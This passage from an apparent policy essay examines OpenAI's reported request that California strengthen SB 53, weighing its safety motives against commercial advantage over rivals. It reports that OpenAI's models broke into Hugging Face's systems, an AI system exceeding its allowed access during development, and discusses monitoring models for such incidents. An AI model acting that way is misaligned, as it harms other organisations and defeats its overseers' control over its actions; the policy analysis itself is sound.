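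The AI Office could reduce this problem by asking developers for an up-to-date test of any old model they use as a reference. One test could support several later releases, so the extra work would be modest.

### OpenAI's request to California

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom to argue for fewer state requirements, and it lobbied against SB 53. A year later, it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI said this would "raise the safety and security bar across the industry".

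OpenAI had good safety reasons to change its mind. Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems the month before, and SB 53 mostly required developers to report such incidents, not to watch for them. Another developer's models could do the same, and the public might blame the whole industry.

The change would also have suited OpenAI commercially. The company was already paying for better monitoring and security, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A legal requirement would add little to its costs, but rivals without similar measures would have to pay for them. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect established companies from newer ones. OpenAI had itself warned in a 2025 letter that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

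However, most start-ups would be exempt unless California also lowered SB 53's revenue threshold. If it didn't, the extra costs would fall mainly on OpenAI's large competitors, which can afford them.

Kimura thought the rules could both help OpenAI and be necessary for safety. The two motives are hard to separate, because a developer may not be able to keep up expensive precautions that its rivals don't take. If monitoring slows OpenAI's research and its rivals don't have to do it, competition will push OpenAI to cut back on monitoring. A law that raises its rivals' costs would also make OpenAI's own precautions easier to sustain.

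Like FAR.AI's standard, OpenAI's request would have other developers adopt something a leading developer already does. It would probably have improved the weakest developers' monitoring, but OpenAI had already begun most of what it required. A request for a safeguard that OpenAI lacked would have been stronger evidence that safety was the main motive.
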